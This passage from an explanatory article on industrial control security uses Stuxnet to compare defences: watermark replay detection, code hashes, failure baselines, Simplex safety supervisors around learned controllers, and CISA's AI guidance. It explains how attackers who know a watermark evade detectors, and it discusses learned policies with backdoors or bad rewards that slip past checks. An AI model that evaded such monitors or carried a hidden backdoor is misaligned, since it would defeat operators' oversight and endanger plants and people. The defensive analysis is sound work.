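If φ has variance U, the residual's variance rises from q to q + 2b²U. The ratio ρ (rho) = b²U/q is the strength of the watermark's effect compared with the normal disturbance. The average of g rises from 1 to 1 + 2ρ.

The cost depends on the same ratio. The watermark disturbs the plant all the time, and if the normal disturbance comes from the process and not from the sensor, the variance of the measurement grows by a factor of 1 + ρ. The table assumes a threshold that gives a false alarm on 0.5 percent of readings:

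| Watermark strength, ρ | Average of g during a replay | Chance of an alarm per replayed reading | Increase in the plant's normal fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | None |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 21 | 54% | 232% |

A weak watermark can still work if the detector combines many readings, and a valve attack lasting two hours would have given it plenty.

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues call this active detection, because the defender changes the system to reveal an attack that would otherwise stay hidden. They also describe a "moving target" method, which changes how the system itself behaves.

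### When watermarking fails

The attacker must not be able to read the watermark. Stuxnet's code sat between the plant's program and its outputs, so it could have read any watermark that the program generated. Version 0.5 would still have failed the test, because the old readings it replayed would not have matched the current watermark. But Stuxnet's designers could have changed their code if they had known about the watermark, so the detector belongs on separate equipment. The later version of Stuxnet would have stopped a detector inside the S7-315 program along with the rest of that program.

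An attacker who knows the watermark signal and the plant's response to it can calculate convincing false measurements instead of replaying old ones. In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) found that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme fails against attackers who can infer the system's model.

The plant also needs equipment that can carry the signal. The isolation valves at Natanz could only open or close. In footage from 2012, Langner found valves that can open partway, but Iran may not have had them in 2007. The drives could have carried a watermark as tiny changes in rotor speed.

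*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), on false data in reactor signals, also points out that watermarks make control less efficient and that there is too little real-world data to measure how often such methods miss an attack. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) instead tries to identify replayed reactor signals from the data alone.

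### Tests in 2025 and 2026

A fixed watermark may be too weak at one moment and needlessly strong at another. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to adjust its strength. They tested it on a real stepper motor of the kind used in 3D printers, with an attack that reversed the motor's commands while replaying old position readings. The detector identified the attack with certainty within five readings.

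The watermark was weak in normal motion. The published figures for the motor imply that ρ was at most about 0.1, which is too low to explain such quick detection. A stronger watermark during the attack, or other differences between the recording and the current commands, probably helped.

In simulations by Aftabi and colleagues, cutting the watermark's maximum strength to a quarter reduced its energy use to about a third, but raised the average delay before detection from about one reading to more than 16. The method also needs data from normal operation and separate tuning for each process.

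*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a learned controller. In the simulation, a robot arm guided by a camera reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and an attacker replaces the camera images with old ones. Simple values for a and b can't describe how an image changes, so a second neural network predicts how a compressed version of the image should change in response to each command.

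The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the watermark, typically after 1.2 seconds, and none without it. But the detector also raised a false alarm in six of 30 runs without an attack. If one run in 1,000 were under attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine.

Neither test involved an attacker who knew the watermark. Watermarking also can't expose a learned controller that does harm while its readings are true, whether the cause is a backdoor or a bad reward.

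### Checking the code

A code-integrity check compares the program in a PLC with a trusted copy, often by calculating a short number, called a hash, from each. Almost any change to the program changes the hash. The early version of Stuxnet altered the PLC's program about 30 days before it attacked, and the later version usually did so at least 13 days before, so a weekly check would normally have found the change in time.

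Engineers had to check the controller's program from a clean computer, because an infected one showed them the original program. Langner notes that searching for a single file name was enough to identify an infected laptop, but nobody outside the operation knew the name until analysts had examined the malware. It is safer for engineers to keep a computer only for checking and never open project files on it.

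For a learned controller, a matching hash shows that nobody has changed the policy since engineers approved it. A backdoor introduced during training would already be in the approved copy, as would any behaviour that comes from a bad reward. A policy that keeps learning during operation changes legitimately, so engineers would have to approve it again after every update.

An engineer can read an ordinary PLC program and find, for example, the rule that closes a valve above a certain vibration. A neural network has no such rule to find, because all its weights together determine each response. The engineer also can't test every case, because ten measurements with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million a second.

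### Comparing breakages with a baseline

An attacker who broke a total of six extra centrifuges a month across six cascades would raise the average number of failures from 24 a quarter to 42. If failures were independent, an alarm set at 39 failures a quarter would go off by chance only about once in 80 years, yet it would detect this attack in 70 percent of quarters. Real failures cluster, so the threshold would have to be higher to keep false alarms that rare.

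The baseline must also come from a period without sabotage. According to the journalists' dates, the early version reached Natanz in the plant's first year, so the operators may never have had a clean record. The later version probably caused enough breakages to exceed any sensible baseline, but the number of breakages would have shown only that something was wrong. The exact times of the failures could have pointed to a synchronised attack.

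The owners of a learned controller can test it by leaving half of their machines on the old program. If the machines it runs wear out faster, the controller is the likely cause. But the owners would find this out only after the damage was done. Counting stops and starts would reveal the problem with the fan in the first week.

### A safety layer around a learned controller

Engineers can surround a policy they don't fully understand with a simpler system that they do. In a Simplex design, a supervisor watches the plant and hands control to a trusted backup before the plant reaches a dangerous state. For a single upper limit, it must switch at

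x(switch) = x(max) − r × d

where r is the fastest rate at which the policy can raise the quantity and d is the time the backup needs to stop the rise. Suppose a rotor has to stay below 1,115 Hz, the converter can add 3.5 Hz a second and the backup needs two seconds. The supervisor then has to switch at 1,108 Hz.

The supervisor can guarantee that the rotor stays below the limit whatever the policy does, even if the policy has a backdoor. But the guarantee holds only if the speed reading is true, the values of r and d are right, the backup works and the policy cannot change the supervisor.

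Parameshwaran and colleagues tested a supervisor that stops the robot arm when the replay detector's confidence is high enough. The robot came within three centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 replays without the supervisor and in none with it, although two of the 30 stops came before the attack began. The supervisor relied on joint and speed sensors that the attacker could not falsify, and the researchers do not claim a formal guarantee.

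Stopping suits a robot arm, but a backup for centrifuges would have to hold the speed steady or follow the staged stopping procedure.

A safety layer also can't protect against a hazard that its designers left out. A supervisor with only an upper speed limit would allow any number of slowdowns. Engineers can program it to add up wear with Miner's rule and block further stops once the machine has used its yearly allowance, but this protection depends on how accurately they estimate the wear.

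### Official guidance

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It recommends that owners of critical infrastructure first ask whether established technology would do the job. Owners who use AI should limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, and record the AI's inputs and outputs.

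The document's advice that would have helped most at Natanz is to train staff to check AI outputs against other sources, including vibration sensors and their own senses. The document also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than separate sensors or automatic limits. Natanz had operators, but their screens showed false readings. If a learned controller's reward is badly chosen, a person might approve every stop of the fan because each one looks reasonable. There may also be too many decisions to check, as with the policy for the factory heating network, which acts every three minutes, or 480 times a day.

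CISA says it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants, and warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards such plants require. It recommends setting safe operating bounds but leaves owners to work out what those bounds should be, so they will include a limit on wear only if someone thinks to add one.

The table compares the defences. Its last two columns distinguish a policy that someone has tampered with from one that engineers trained towards the wrong goal.

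| Defence | Early version | Later version | Tampered policy | Badly chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software, air gaps and patches | Not enough | Not enough | Help only against later tampering | No |
| Fixed limits | Yes, with a separate pressure switch | Yes for the speed-up; the slowdown needs its own limit | Yes, for the quantities they limit | Only if they limit wear |
| Separate protection | Yes, without a data link to the PLC | Only if it controls speed | Yes, for the hazards it covers | Only if it covers wear |
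| Separate measurement | Yes, with a pressure gauge | Yes, with sound or motor current | Exposes false readings | Only if it measures wear |
| Watermarking | Possibly, if the valves could carry the signal | Possibly, with a detector outside the PLC | Only if the attacker also falsifies readings | No |
| Code-integrity check | Yes, from a clean computer | Yes, from a clean computer | Only for changes after approval | No |
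| Breakage baseline | Doubtful, without a clean record | Yes, but it would not identify the cause | Only after damage | Only after damage |
| Safety layer around the policy | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, for the hazards it covers, if its readings are true | Only if it counts wear |
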